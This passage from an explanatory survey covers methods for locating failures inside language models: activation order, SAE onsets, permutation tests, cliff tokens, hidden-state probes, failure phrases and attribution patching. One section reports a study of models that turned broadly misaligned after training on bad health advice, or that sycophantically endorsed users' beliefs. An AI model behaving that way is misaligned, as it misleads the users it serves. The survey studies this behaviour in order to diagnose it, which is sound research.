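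Features can also be ordered by the layer at which each first passes a threshold at a given token. For example, the right answer might become detectable in layer 12 in one run and layer 20 in another. To measure this, a researcher has to track the same feature across layers, for example by using one fixed direction throughout. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on different layers have different features, so the researcher would first have to match them up. The internal state vector also tends to get longer from layer to layer, so a feature can pass a fixed threshold without making up a larger share of the state.

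### Thresholds

The choice of threshold can reverse the order of two components. In this invented example, K rises gradually and L rises suddenly:

| Token | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of K | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Activation of L | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

With a threshold of 0.3, K starts first, at token 6. With 0.5, K and L both start at token 7. With 0.7, L starts first. An order that holds only for a narrow range of thresholds is weak evidence.

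SAE features have a natural threshold of zero, but their onsets can still be unreliable. *Priors in Time* (2025) notes that ordinary SAEs assume features are independent from one token to the next. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports that features representing concepts commonly activate at scattered positions. The first may be a stray activation well before the model actually uses the concept. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that the signal along a feature's direction persists in the model's state at later tokens. A feature may therefore look inactive while some of its signal is still available to later layers.

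The order of features may also reflect the order of the words. Ma and colleagues activated supposed reasoning features by inserting single words into unrelated text, and also tested pairs and triples of words. If features K and L both respond to wording, we can infer from "K before L" only that one phrase came before another in the prompt. Comparing prompts that have the same wording up to the relevant point would rule this out.

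### Window length and chance findings

A longer window captures more of the context but occurs in fewer runs. F3 has only four active components, so it contains no window of five. Dallmeier and colleagues found no further benefit from windows longer than eight calls, partly because they miss any list of calls shorter than the window.

The best sequence length depends on the data. *Taxi* (2026) studied how AI agents that examine code move between behaviours such as reading a file and recovering from an error. Knowing an agent's current behaviour lowered the uncertainty about its next one from about 4.2 bits per step to 3.3. Adding the previous behaviour lowered it by at most another 0.02 bits, so pairs of behaviours were almost as informative as triples. Nobody has shown that the same is true of activations, or of predicting failure.

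With *n* components, there are *n*ᵏ possible sequences of length *k*, so the number rises steeply with length. The 24,576 SAE features in the GPT-2 study could form about 604 million ordered pairs and 15 trillion ordered triples. Programs produce far fewer sequences than are possible, because the same code and loops run repeatedly. When Dallmeier and colleagues recorded the calls that AspectJ's classes received, they found only 13,920 different sequences with a window of five calls. A language model's activations may be less repetitive.

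With so many candidates, some will match the failures by chance. If 20 components become active in a random order in each of three failures and four successes, a given pair has a 1 in 64 chance (2/2⁷) of having one order in every failure and the opposite order in every success. The 20 components form 190 pairs, so about three pairs should separate the outcomes perfectly even though order has no effect. With 100 components, the expected number is about 77.

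A permutation test measures this risk. The researcher shuffles the labels "failed" and "successful" among the runs, repeats the whole search, and counts how often the best score is at least as high as the original one. The seven invented runs can be labelled with three failures in 35 ways. In three of these, some window of two occurs in every run labelled as a failure and in no other run. For example, Q → L would be perfect if P1, P2 and P3 were the failures. A perfect score like K → L's would therefore arise 9% of the time if the labels were random.

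More runs make coincidences much rarer. With 20 failures and 20 successes, a randomly ordered pair would separate them perfectly about once in 550 billion attempts. But real patterns usually have exceptions, so a researcher has to accept imperfect scores, which chance produces more easily. Searching for sequences in half of the runs and testing the best ones on the other half helps rule out these coincidences. Neither more runs nor this test protects against confounders, because an unusual wording that reverses K and L will do so in the other half too.

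### Scoring sequences inside neural networks

The pathways that Hashemifar and colleagues found in image classifiers are sequences only in a limited sense. They traced the output score backwards through the network to calculate each neuron's share of it, called its relevance. In each layer, they kept the smallest group of neurons whose total relevance exceeded 70% of the score, and linked the most suspicious of these into pathways.

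Such a pathway follows the order of the layers, which is the same for every image. Each neuron is also scored separately, so a pathway can link neurons that were never active in the same failure. For example, two neurons both have a Tarantula score of 1 if one is active in half of the failures, the other is active in the other half, and neither is active in any success.

Recurrent neural networks, an older design for processing text, fit the idea of a sequence better. They read one token at a time and update a single internal state, so the sequence of states depends on the input. In *PAFL*, Ishimoto, Kondo and colleagues simplified recurrent networks into diagrams with a limited number of states and a probability for each transition. They then scored short sequences of consecutive transitions for suspiciousness.

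According to *PAFL*, these scores identified faulty parts when the sequences had more than one element. In 66.74% of the experimental settings, the method was better than earlier fault localisation at picking out inputs related to the network's errors. The group's earlier technical report, *Fault Localization for RNNs based on Probabilistic Automata and n-grams* (2022), compared the method with random selection on two difficult text datasets. The network was less accurate on the method's selections than on the random ones in 83% of the settings. These tests show that suspicious sequences are associated with errors, but not that they cause them.

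*LUNA* (2023) built models of this kind from language models' internal states, and Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a similar approach in *PoLLMgraph* to detect hallucinations. They grouped the internal states at each token of an answer into clusters, then estimated how often each cluster follows another in truthful and in hallucinated answers. If a transition has a probability of 0.6 in hallucinated answers and 0.2 in truthful ones, seeing it triples the odds that the answer is hallucinated.

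With the better of the researchers' clustering methods, this version had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.73 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit false answers from models. The best competing methods reached 0.64 to 0.67. On a second dataset, HaluEval, this version beat the best competing method for only one of the four models.

A version with an extra layer of hidden states did much better, at 0.83 to 0.88 on TruthfulQA. Zhu and colleagues attribute their method's success to state transitions, but their prediction formula assumes that each hidden state is independent of the one before. Under that assumption, shuffling the clusters within an answer leaves its score unchanged. They used transitions when fitting the model, so order may have helped to define the hidden states. But the final score mainly measures which states occurred and how often, so the paper's strongest result is poor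 evidence that order is useful.

Other recent studies cover parts of the problem. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) scores the transitions between reasoning steps to detect the first error. *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* (2026) tests whether drift towards typical errors can separate wrong solutions from correct ones, but it uses the highest score from any step, which doesn't depend on the order of the steps. *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (2026) intervenes on neurons that distinguish successful from failed reasoning, but selects them without considering the order in which they activate.

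No study found so far tests whether the order in which a language model's components become active is associated with failure, and then changes that order to see whether the failures stop. Whether the method carries over from programs to language models is therefore untested. In the invented example, the experiment would be to suppress K until L is active, then check whether the answers improve.

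### Sequences of words in the prompt

Researchers have done more to test whether sequences in the input cause failures. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (Sun, Gai and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations to subsequences of the prompt, which are tokens that keep their order but needn't be adjacent. In one example, Olmo-7B has to name a successful singer from a short description. Adding the sentence "he never watched the Lion King" makes the model more likely to answer "Elton John", who composed songs for that film. The sentence gives no reason to choose him, but some of its words are associated with his name.

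They measure the link between a subsequence and an output like this:

association = log [P(output, given that the prompt contains the subsequence) ÷ P(output)]

If the model names Elton John in 2% of answers overall and in 16% of answers to prompts that contain the subsequence, the association is log 8, or about 2.1. A hallucination is likely when the wrong answer has stronger associations with the prompt than the right one does.

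Sun and colleagues look for the trigger by generating many new sentences that contain randomly chosen parts of the original prompt and recording how often the same hallucination appears. This is stronger evidence than a score computed from existing runs, because the researchers decide which tokens appear. The method also favours triggers that work in many contexts over those that matter in only one prompt. They report that it identified more causal subsequences than standard attribution methods.

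However, the method measures this association by comparing prompts that contain the subsequence with prompts in general, not with prompts that contain the same words in a different order. A strong association therefore doesn't show that the order matters. The method also changes only the prompt, so it doesn't identify the components that turn the trigger into a wrong answer. Sun and colleagues prove that layer *l* of a transformer can represent subsequences of fewer than 2*ˡ* tokens, so by layer 3 a single state could encode the order of up to seven tokens. But a trained model may not have learned to do this.

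### Comparing a computation with a correct version of itself

Comparing activations in order works much better when a correct version of the same computation exists. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang et al., 2026) uses this method to diagnose faults in serving frameworks, the software that runs language models for users. These faults can make a model's answers worse without producing an error message. In one case, Gemma 3's accuracy on a common benchmark fell by nearly 30% in the vLLM framework. Developers misdiagnosed the problem for months before finding that vLLM applied a limited attention window to every layer instead of only some.

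Their system, Ekka, runs the same model on the same prompt in the faulty framework and in a trusted one. It uses a language model to work out which components correspond and to write code that puts their activations into the same format. Small differences are normal, because both frameworks round numbers to save memory. Ekka therefore divides the faulty framework's error by the error that rounding alone causes in the trusted one:

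error ratio = distance of the faulty framework's activation from the full-precision value ÷ distance of the trusted framework's rounded activation from the same value

A correct component has a ratio near 1. In the tests by Gu and colleagues, 99% of the correct components stayed below about 1.4, while the faulty ones had ratios between 3.13 and 1,094. Ekka goes through the components in the order they run and looks for the first one whose ratio rises above 1.5 and stays high. A brief spike usually means the activations were badly aligned.

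Gu and colleagues tested Ekka on 17 real faults. Its list of up to three possible faulty components included the correct one in 80% of single attempts. Two general-purpose coding agents scored 28 and 34 percentage points lower. Ekka requires a fault that reproducibly changes the activations, so it is less suited to faults that depend on the timing of simultaneous requests.

The earliest lasting difference is informative here because both frameworks have the same weights, prompt and intended computation. Any difference larger than rounding is an error, and the first one can't result from an earlier error in the components that Ekka compared. Later differences may be consequences of the first.

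A learned failure usually has no such reference. If a model has learned to give "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, a faultless framework running the same weights will also produce "Sydney", with an error ratio near 1 throughout. A successful run on another prompt isn't a substitute, because its activations start to differ at the first token where the prompts differ, whether or not that token matters. Another model that answers correctly has different weights, and often different components, so its activations may differ everywhere. An earlier version of the same model is closer, but if further training changed weights in every layer, small differences will appear from the first layer onward, and finding the earliest one will do little to explain the failure.

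## Can order show where in a long output the failure began?

Researchers usually have no correct version of the same computation to compare a learned failure with. But when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, they can stop the text at any point and have the model continue it many times. If most continuations from one point reach the right answer but almost none from a slightly later point do, something went wrong between the two. Finding that stretch would narrow the search for a faulty component from thousands of tokens to a few.

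### Three meanings of where a failure begins

A failure might begin at the first visible mistake, the first internal sign of trouble, or the step that, if changed, would have restored the right answer, and these can be in three different places.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* that the first step a careful reader would reject may only expose an earlier error. For example, if a solution wrongly assumes that a number is even, the assumption may look harmless until a later step halves the number and gets a fraction. The researchers therefore check both whether each step follows from the earlier ones and whether it supports the next.

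Signs of a wrong answer can appear in a model's internal state well before the text contains an error. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe on the internal state after the first reasoning step predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.79, while a classifier that read only the text of that step reached 0.59. The internal signal may partly reflect how hard the question was, so it doesn't show that anything had gone wrong by then.

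Finding the step whose change would have restored the answer requires continuations. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, generated 64 from each token position to estimate this quantity:

success probability at token *t* = P(correct answer, given the prompt and the text up to token *t*)

A token counts as a cliff if the success probability drops there by more than 0.1 plus a margin for sampling noise. When factorising 1,092, Llama-3.1-8B wrote a second 7 where it needed a 3, and that token was both the visible mistake and the cliff. In an output from Qwen3-4B, the success probability fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and from 0.44 to 0.16 at a later one, but neither token was the arithmetic error. The model then wrote "But wait", the probability recovered to 0.80, and the final answer was correct.

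Ko and colleagues also generated new continuations from just before and just after the first cliff in each failed output. For Llama-3.1-8B on school-level maths problems, 60% of the continuations from before the cliff succeeded, compared with 23% from after it. Changing one token can therefore make many of these outputs succeed.

Some of the cliffs are probably false alarms. Depending on the model, 9–48% of the cliffs occurred at tokens to which the model had assigned a probability above 99%. Nearly all continuations from just before such a token will include it, so the true success probability can't fall there by more than one percentage point. With 64 continuations per position, chance alone would produce a cliff every few hundred tokens even if the true probability stayed at 50%.

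### Looking for the failing step in the activations

Ko and colleagues used more than 4,000 GPU hours on continuations for 1,610 outputs. A probe that found the failing step from activations would need much less compute. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested several such probes in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*.

They used the reasoning models Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on 35,854 hard maths problems. Each model produced 144,000 texts, of which about 28,700 were wrong for Qwen3-4B and about 24,900 for Qwen3-8B. The researchers divided every text into steps of at least 400 tokens. For the wrong texts, they generated continuations from the start, from each of the first two steps and from every second step after that. They generated eight continuations at each point, except for some points where they generated 16.

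A low success rate at one step doesn't mean the text is lost, because the model may still correct itself. Subhnil and colleagues therefore looked ahead:

best reachable rate at step *t* = highest success rate at step *t* or any later step

failing step = first step where the best reachable rate is 0.1 or less

In this invented example, the success rate reaches zero at step 2, but the text recovers at step 3, so the failing step is step 4.

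| Step | 0 (start) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| Best reachable rate | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |

Many wrong texts have no failing step in this sense. In just over half of the wrong texts, the best reachable rate was already 0.1 or less at the start, so the model had little chance of solving the problem. Another 5–9% could still have succeeded at the last point tested. Only the remaining 38–39% became unrecoverable partway through.

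The main test used a "pointer probe", a small transformer trained on 8,971 texts with known failing steps. It read activations from layers 23 and 24 at every step of a finished text and picked the most likely failing step. A second type of probe, the "value probe", predicted the success rate at each step, and the researchers calculated the failing step from those predictions. A prediction counted as a hit if it fell within two steps of the labelled failing step.

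The researchers compared the probes with a rule that ignores the activations and guesses a fixed fraction *f* of the way through:

predicted step = *f* × (number of steps − 1), rounded

If *f* is 0.75 and a text has 21 steps, the rule picks step 15, which counts as a hit if the failing step is anywhere from 13 to 17. The researchers chose the *f* that worked best on other problems.

| Model | Probe | Failed texts tested | Hits, probe | Hits, length rule |
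|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | pointer | 2,289 | 46.3% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | pointer, second set of labels | 818 | 42.9% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | value, second set of labels | 205–242 per run | 36.4% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | value | 2,805–2,918 per run | 42.9% | 50.3% |

The pointer probe didn't beat the length rule in any of ten training runs on the 2,289 texts. The difference in the first row could be due to chance, so the probe was probably about as good as the rule. In about a third of the texts, exactly one of the two scored a hit, so the probe wasn't just reproducing the rule's guesses. Averaging five pointer probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points in one version of the training and by 1.7 points in the other, though the 1.7-point gain could be due to chance.

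Despite these results, the activations may still contain the information. A software error made the probes read each step's activations too early, and for about half the texts the reading for the final step came from an earlier step. The labels are also noisy. If a text still has a 20% chance of success, eight independent continuations will all fail 17% of the time. When Subhnil and colleagues labelled 815 texts twice with different continuations, 84 changed failure type. Nobody knows how well even a perfect probe could score against such labels. The researchers also tested only one family of models, and only on maths.

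### Why claims about order need a position baseline

Failing steps tend to come late in these texts, typically 70–75% of the way through, so anything that changes steadily as a text goes on will be associated with them. Without the length rule, the probe's 46% hit rate might therefore be mistaken for evidence that it had found the failure.

Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether the final answer would be correct. For Qwen3-8B, the predicted chance of success was 3.5 percentage points lower at the failing step than at the other steps of the same text. The difference fell to 0.5 points when the failing step was compared only with steps at a similar position. For Qwen3-4B, the same comparison reduced the difference from 2.1 points to 0.2, and the remaining 0.2 could be due to chance.

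Ordered pairs and activation windows can also appear near a failure just because of their position in the text. Suppose "K before L" usually appears three-quarters of the way through any long text, because that is where the model starts to sum up. The pattern will often occur near a failing step in that part of the text, even if it has nothing to do with the failure. A fair test compares the failing step with steps at the same relative position in both successful and failed texts.

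A difference between early and late errors can be due to something other than their position. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) found that errors in early reasoning steps carried through to the answer 33.5% of the time, compared with 22.5% for late ones. Among cases with three or four steps remaining, the rates were about the same, at 29.4% for early errors and 30.6% for late ones. Short texts from harder tasks accounted for most of the 30.6% rate, so a comparison should also match texts on length and difficulty.

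The final answer is another source of misleading late signals. In *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested detectors meant to judge the reasoning in a text. One check replaces the final answer with the correct one, and the other deletes the steps that announce the answer. Neither changes the rest of the reasoning, so a detector that relies on the reasoning should still separate texts that originally had right answers from those that had wrong ones.

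Several detectors failed these checks. On hard science questions answered by Gemma-3-27B, a detector called RACE had an AUROC of 0.24 with the correct answer inserted and 0.59 with the answer steps deleted. When RACE received each text one step at a time, its score changed most when the final answer appeared. Some other detectors' scores changed sharply during the early steps and then levelled off. A jump in such a score may therefore mark the final answer or the start of the text rather than the point where the reasoning failed.

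These detectors use several sampled texts rather than activations, but the same checks would be useful for probes. Zollicoffer and colleagues acknowledge that passing these checks isn't enough to show that a method evaluates the reasoning. Their detector was stable largely because it is designed to leave out the answer steps.

### Phrases that go with failure

A researcher can look for wording that tends to appear in failed texts instead of predicting a position. Wang and Chen (2026) did this in *Where RL Breaks* for models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

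They collected phrases of three to six tokens from the reasoning texts and kept those that occurred at least 20 times and in at least 0.1% of texts. After removing phrases made up mostly of digits or formatting and merging near-duplicates, they ranked the rest by this measure:

accuracy of a phrase = correct texts that contain it ÷ all texts that contain it

Sorting phrases from lowest to highest accuracy gives the same order as sorting them from highest to lowest Tarantula score. Both measures depend only on the ratio of failed to successful texts that contain the phrase.

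For OLMo2-1B, a small model trained on school-level maths problems, the worst phrases were about checking and correcting. Only 5.6% of its texts containing "Let's recheck" were correct. For stronger models on harder questions, the worst phrases often named specific operations. All 56 of Qwen3-4B's texts containing "the inverse of A" were wrong. When Wang and Chen tested a set of OLMo2-1B's failure phrases on texts from later in training, 24% of the texts with one of these phrases were correct, compared with 44% of the rest.

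They then searched large text collections for passages containing the phrases, trained the original model on 35 million tokens of these passages, and repeated the reinforcement learning. As a control, they did the same with passages containing neutral phrases such as "step 1". The failure phrases gave better final accuracy than the control in 10 of 11 settings, though the gains were small.

Wang and Chen added the passages partway through OLMo2-1B's original training. Over three runs, the model's average accuracy on school-level maths was 38.2% with the failure phrases, 36.2% with neutral phrases and 37.4% with no extra text. Accuracy varied by about one point between runs, so the failure phrases' 0.8-point gain over no extra text could be noise.

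Better accuracy wouldn't prove that the phrases had located the failures either. After the extra training, "Let's recheck" appeared in 2,166 texts, up from 591, but only 6.3% of them were correct. Wang and Chen accept that they can't attribute the overall gain to the diagnosed failures alone. Accuracy in texts containing "The inverse of A" improved much more, from 0% to 49.9%, but the number of those texts also rose from 56 to 2,219, so the two percentages probably cover different mixes of questions.

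### Cause, symptom or reaction

Wang and Chen call their phrase scores associational because the scores don't measure the effect of inserting a phrase. They also state that the phrases don't cause the failures, but they didn't test this.

"Let's recheck" could cause a failure if it leads the model to abandon a correct solution. It could be a symptom if the model tends to write it when it is already failing. It could also be a reaction to an earlier error, and might even help, as "But wait" seems to have done in Qwen3-4B's successful text.

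Comparing attempts at the same question rules out some explanations, such as the question being too hard for the model. Of the questions where OLMo2-1B wrote a failure phrase, it answered 46% correctly in at least one of its five attempts. But two attempts may already have diverged before the phrase appears, and the failed one may contain an earlier error.

A better test starts from the exact text before the phrase, where the activations are the same whichever way the model continues. The researcher generates one group of continuations that begin with the phrase and another in which the model can't write it at that point. In the invented cases below, the model would normally write the phrase 20% of the time.

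| Role of the phrase | Success before the phrase | Success with it | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 58% | 10% | 70% |
| Symptom | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Helpful reaction | 6% | 10% | 5% |

The phrase has an accuracy of 10% in all three cases, so Wang and Chen's ranking doesn't distinguish them. Preventing the phrase fixes the output only in the first case. In the other two, the chance of success was already low before the phrase appeared, so the researcher should look for an earlier drop.

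Wang and Chen suggest inserting a phrase and measuring the effect on success, but leave this for future work. Inserting a phrase where the model would never have written it may cause an unusual kind of failure. A researcher could instead block a phrase such as "Let's recheck", but the model may then write "I should check this again" and continue in the same way, which would hide the phrase's effect.

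The position of the change matters too. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), a model given reasoning that ended with a wrong answer followed that answer 59% of the time. The rate fell to 2% when the wrong answer appeared in a heading before the question instead. An inserted phrase should therefore leave any stated answer where it was, and the comparison text should contain a neutral phrase of similar length in the same place.

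## How can a component active in both outputs contribute more to the failed one?

Even when researchers trace a failure to a short stretch of text, most of the components active there are also active in successful outputs. A component's contribution to an output depends on its activation and on how strongly that activation affects the output. The same activation can affect two outputs differently, so a component can make a failed output much more likely while contributing little to a successful one.

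The gradient is the rate at which some measure of the output changes as a feature's activation increases slightly. A common measure is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an output, so a more probable output has a lower loss. If slightly increasing a feature's activation lowers the loss of a wrong answer, the feature favours that answer.

### From ablation to attribution

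The direct way to measure a feature's contribution is mean ablation, which replaces its activation with an average value and runs the model again:

effect of mean ablation = loss with the feature at its average − loss with the feature at its actual activation

A positive effect means the output becomes less probable when the feature returns to its average, so the feature's unusual activity was supporting that output. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) start from this definition in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, a study from OpenAI. They estimate the effect rather than measuring it directly, because each feature would need its own run of the model and they typically use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with two million features.

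Suppose a feature has activation *x* and average *x̄*, and the gradient of the loss is *g*. Ablation changes the activation by *x̄* − *x*. If the gradient stayed constant along the way, the loss would change by *g* × (*x̄* − *x*), which gives:

attribution = −*g* × (*x* − *x̄*)

This is a first-order estimate, meaning that it treats the loss as a straight line. A single backward pass, the calculation that also drives training, supplies the gradients for all the features at once. Dupre la Tour and Mossing write the formula in terms of the model's whole internal state *a* at prompt token *t*:

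attribution at token *t* = −(*g*ₜ · *d*) × ((*a*ₜ − *ā*) · *d*)

Here *d* is the feature's direction, *ā* is the average state over many prompts, and *g*ₜ is the gradient with respect to the whole state. The dot products give the part of each vector that lies along *d*. The researchers average the result over the tokens of the prompt. For simplicity, they use the state's projection onto *d* instead of the SAE's activation for the feature, so other features with overlapping directions can affect the result.

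### A worked example

In this invented example, a model produces a failed and a successful completion of the same prompt. One feature lies 2 units above its average in both cases. The gradient of the loss along the feature is −0.4 for the failed completion and +0.1 for the successful one:

failed: −(−0.4) × 2 = 0.8

successful: −(0.1) × 2 = −0.2

attribution difference = 0.8 − (−0.2) = 1.0

When two completions share a prompt, the activation difference is 0 for every feature. The gradients still differ because each is computed from the loss of a different completion.

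A feature with a difference of 1.0 helps to explain the odds of failure, because returning it to its average would divide the odds of the failed completion against the successful one by about 2.7 (the number *e*). If the two completions had been equally likely, the failed one would become 0.37 times as likely as the successful one.

Other features on the same prompt could look quite different. Feature A below is the one from the example:

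| Feature | Activation minus average | Gradient, failed | Gradient, successful | Attribution difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | −0.4 | +0.1 | 1.0 |
| B | +5 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| C | 0 | −2.0 | +1.0 | 0 |
| D | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |

B is the most active but supports both completions equally, as a feature for the prompt's topic might. C has the largest gradients, so changing it would have a strong effect, but its activation is at its average, so it contributed nothing here. Dupre la Tour and Mossing similarly distinguish features that could produce an output, which gradients identify, from those that did, which attribution identifies. D favours the successful completion but is less active than usual, and its attribution difference reflects how that shortfall contributed to the failure.

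With a matched pair of different prompts, both the activation and the response can differ. If we measure activation from its average and call −*g* the response, the attribution difference splits exactly into two parts:

attribution difference = (mean response × activation difference) + (mean activation × response difference)

Suppose a component's activation is 3 in the failed run and 2 in the successful one, with responses of 0.4 and 0.2. Multiplying activation by response gives attributions of 1.2 and 0.4. The change in activation accounts for 0.3 of the 0.8 difference, and the change in response accounts for 0.5. A suspiciousness score computed only from activations would miss the 0.5 due to the response.

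### OpenAI's study of paired completions

Dupre la Tour and Mossing applied the method to two misbehaving models. Developers had trained the first to give inaccurate health information, and it then also behaved badly on unrelated subjects, a side effect known as emergent misalignment. The second sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. The researchers collected pairs of good and bad completions to the same prompt, 35 from the first model and 148 from the second. For each model, they averaged the attribution differences over the pairs and kept the 100 features with the largest averages.

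They then tested each feature by steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the model's state or subtracting it while the model writes new completions. GPT-5 graded these completions. Subtracting many of the features made the misbehaving models behave better, and adding many of them made separate, well-behaved models behave worse.

The same feature ranked first in both cases. Adding it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, the largest increases from any feature the researchers tested. The texts that activate it most are political arguments, and steering with it produces inflammatory writing, so they called it the "provocative" feature.

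Adding the feature to a well-behaved model shows that the feature can produce bad behaviour. This is weaker evidence that the feature caused the original failures, since GPT-5 may have marked the steered text as misaligned because of its violent rhetoric, regardless of what caused the original completions. Subtracting a feature from the misbehaving model tests more directly what caused that model's failures.

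Features chosen by attribution also did better than 100 features chosen by activation difference. More of them changed the behaviour, and their average effect was larger. However, this baseline compared the misbehaving model with a separate, well-behaved model. It follows *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2026), which compared a model's internal state before and after further training. The result therefore doesn't show that attribution is better than comparing the activations of one model's failed and successful outputs.

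### Reliable components outweighed by unreliable ones

Attribution includes effects that reach the output through later layers. A simpler method measures only what a component adds directly to the final token scores. *Failure by Interference* used it to study bracket errors in seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters: four sizes of GPT-2, Llama2-7b, CodeLlama-7b and Pythia-6.9b.

The prompts ended in unfinished code such as "print(str(str(454", which needs three closing brackets. Four versions of the task required one, two, three or four closing brackets, and each group was a single token. All the models were almost perfect with one or two brackets. Every GPT-2 model scored 0% with four, and GPT-2 XL also scored 0% with three.

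The study counted a component as correct on a prompt if it gave the right bracket token at least as high a score as the other three. Components that were correct at least 70% of the time in more than one version of the task were considered reliable. Only 4 of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 attention heads and 7 of CodeLlama's 1,024 were reliable. One CodeLlama head was almost always correct in all four versions and did better than the whole model, which averaged 96%.

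Most components were much less selective and often raised the scores of right and wrong tokens together. For example, one CodeLlama neuron promotes the tokens for three and four brackets when its activation is positive, and the token for one bracket when it is negative. Its activation averaged 1.29 on prompts that needed four brackets and −1.04 on prompts that needed one. On a four-bracket prompt, it therefore raises the scores of both the correct token and the incorrect three-bracket token.

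Unreliable components can outweigh the reliable heads even when those heads are as active in a failure as in a success. Suppose the reliable heads give the right token a lead of 3 points, but the unreliable components favour a wrong token by 4. Multiplying the reliable heads' output by 1.5 would raise their contribution to 4.5, which would put the right token ahead by 0.5.

The study strengthened heads in this way by multiplying their outputs by a factor between 1.1 and 2.0. It chose the top heads by ranking them first by the number of versions in which they were accurate, then by a score that combined how often they promoted the right token and how selectively they did so. Strengthening ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on the two harder versions. Strengthening sixty raised every model to about 100% on every version, except GPT-2 Small on the four-bracket version.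 Strengthening neurons alone did little, particularly in the smaller models.

The benefits outside this task were uneven. Strengthening 20 heads raised accuracy on HumanEval, a general coding test, from 11.6% to 17.1% for Llama2-7b but lowered it slightly for CodeLlama. In arithmetic, the study's method raised Pythia's accuracy at multiplication from 14.4% to 34.7%, but GPT-2 XL stayed at 0% on addition.

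The bracket results probably overstate how well the method would work on ordinary code, because the test prompts differed from those used to rank the heads only in the number they contained. The study acknowledges that its synthetic data may have exaggerated the gains. The repairs show that the correct signal was present but too weak. They show less about where the opposing signal came from, because a strong enough push towards the right token would overcome it whatever its source. Weakening the unreliable components would test more directly whether they were the source.

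Strengthening a component can also hurt performance even when the component is important to the task. In GPT-2 Medium, strengthening ten reliable heads gave about 100% accuracy. Also strengthening five heads that patching had identified as important, but which acted at earlier tokens, lowered accuracy to 4%. An estimate of a component's contribution at its actual strength therefore can't predict its effect at twice that strength.

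### When the first-order estimate fails

A gradient describes how the output responds only near the current activation. Suppose an attention weight, which controls how much information a head takes from one token, is σ(*z*) for some internal score *z*. The score is 6 in this run and 0 on average, so ablation would lower the weight from 0.998 to 0.5. But the curve is almost flat at *z* = 6, with a gradient of 0.0025, so the first-order estimate of the drop is 0.0025 × 6 = 0.015, less than a thirtieth of the actual drop.

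*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identified this problem, called saturation, as a common reason attribution misses important components. Integrated gradients reduce it by averaging the gradient at several points between the actual activation and its replacement. At *z* = 5, 3 and 1, the gradients are 0.007, 0.045 and 0.197. Their average, 0.0828, gives an estimate of 0.497, which is almost exactly right. Even a single gradient taken halfway, at *z* = 3, would give 0.27. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) also supports using the halfway point, because in the setting it analyses, the usual estimate has about twice the error of the halfway estimate, in the opposite direction.

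Kramár and colleagues found that attribution also misses components whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If a component adds 10 points to an answer's score directly but removes 9 through later layers, its true effect is 1 point. If attribution estimates the direct effect correctly but overestimates the indirect one by 10%, it gives 10 − 9.9 = 0.1 points.

Interactions between components cause a different problem, because the estimate for each component can be right while their sum is wrong. Suppose a wrong answer's score is A × B, with both components at 2 and their averages at 0. Attribution gives 4 to each component, and ablating either one alone lowers the score by 4. Either method's estimates therefore add up to 8, but ablating both components together lowers the score by only 4. Integrated gradients can divide this effect correctly, giving 2 to each component, if they move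 both components towards their averages together.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured how large the errors are in practice. They compared estimates for attention heads with the exact effects of swapping in activations from an altered prompt. They also tested a second-order correction, which accounts for how quickly the gradient itself changes:

estimate = gradient × change in activation + ½ × curvature × (change in activation)²

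The table shows the average error for the five most important heads, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the names task, the model completes a sentence with the right person's name.

| Model and task | First-order | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
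| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | too costly |

The corrections worked well for GPT-2 and Llama. With Pythia, the changes in activation were so large that a single second-order step more than doubled the error. None of the methods was accurate on Gemma's factual task. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task for models of 8 billion parameters or more.

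Errors of this size can keep a cause off a shortlist. One GPT-2 head that detects repeated names had a true effect of 0.765 and a first-order estimate of 0.174. It was the seventh most important head, but attribution ranked it 27th. Zhang and Wang found that errors like this come mainly from how later layers respond to the change.

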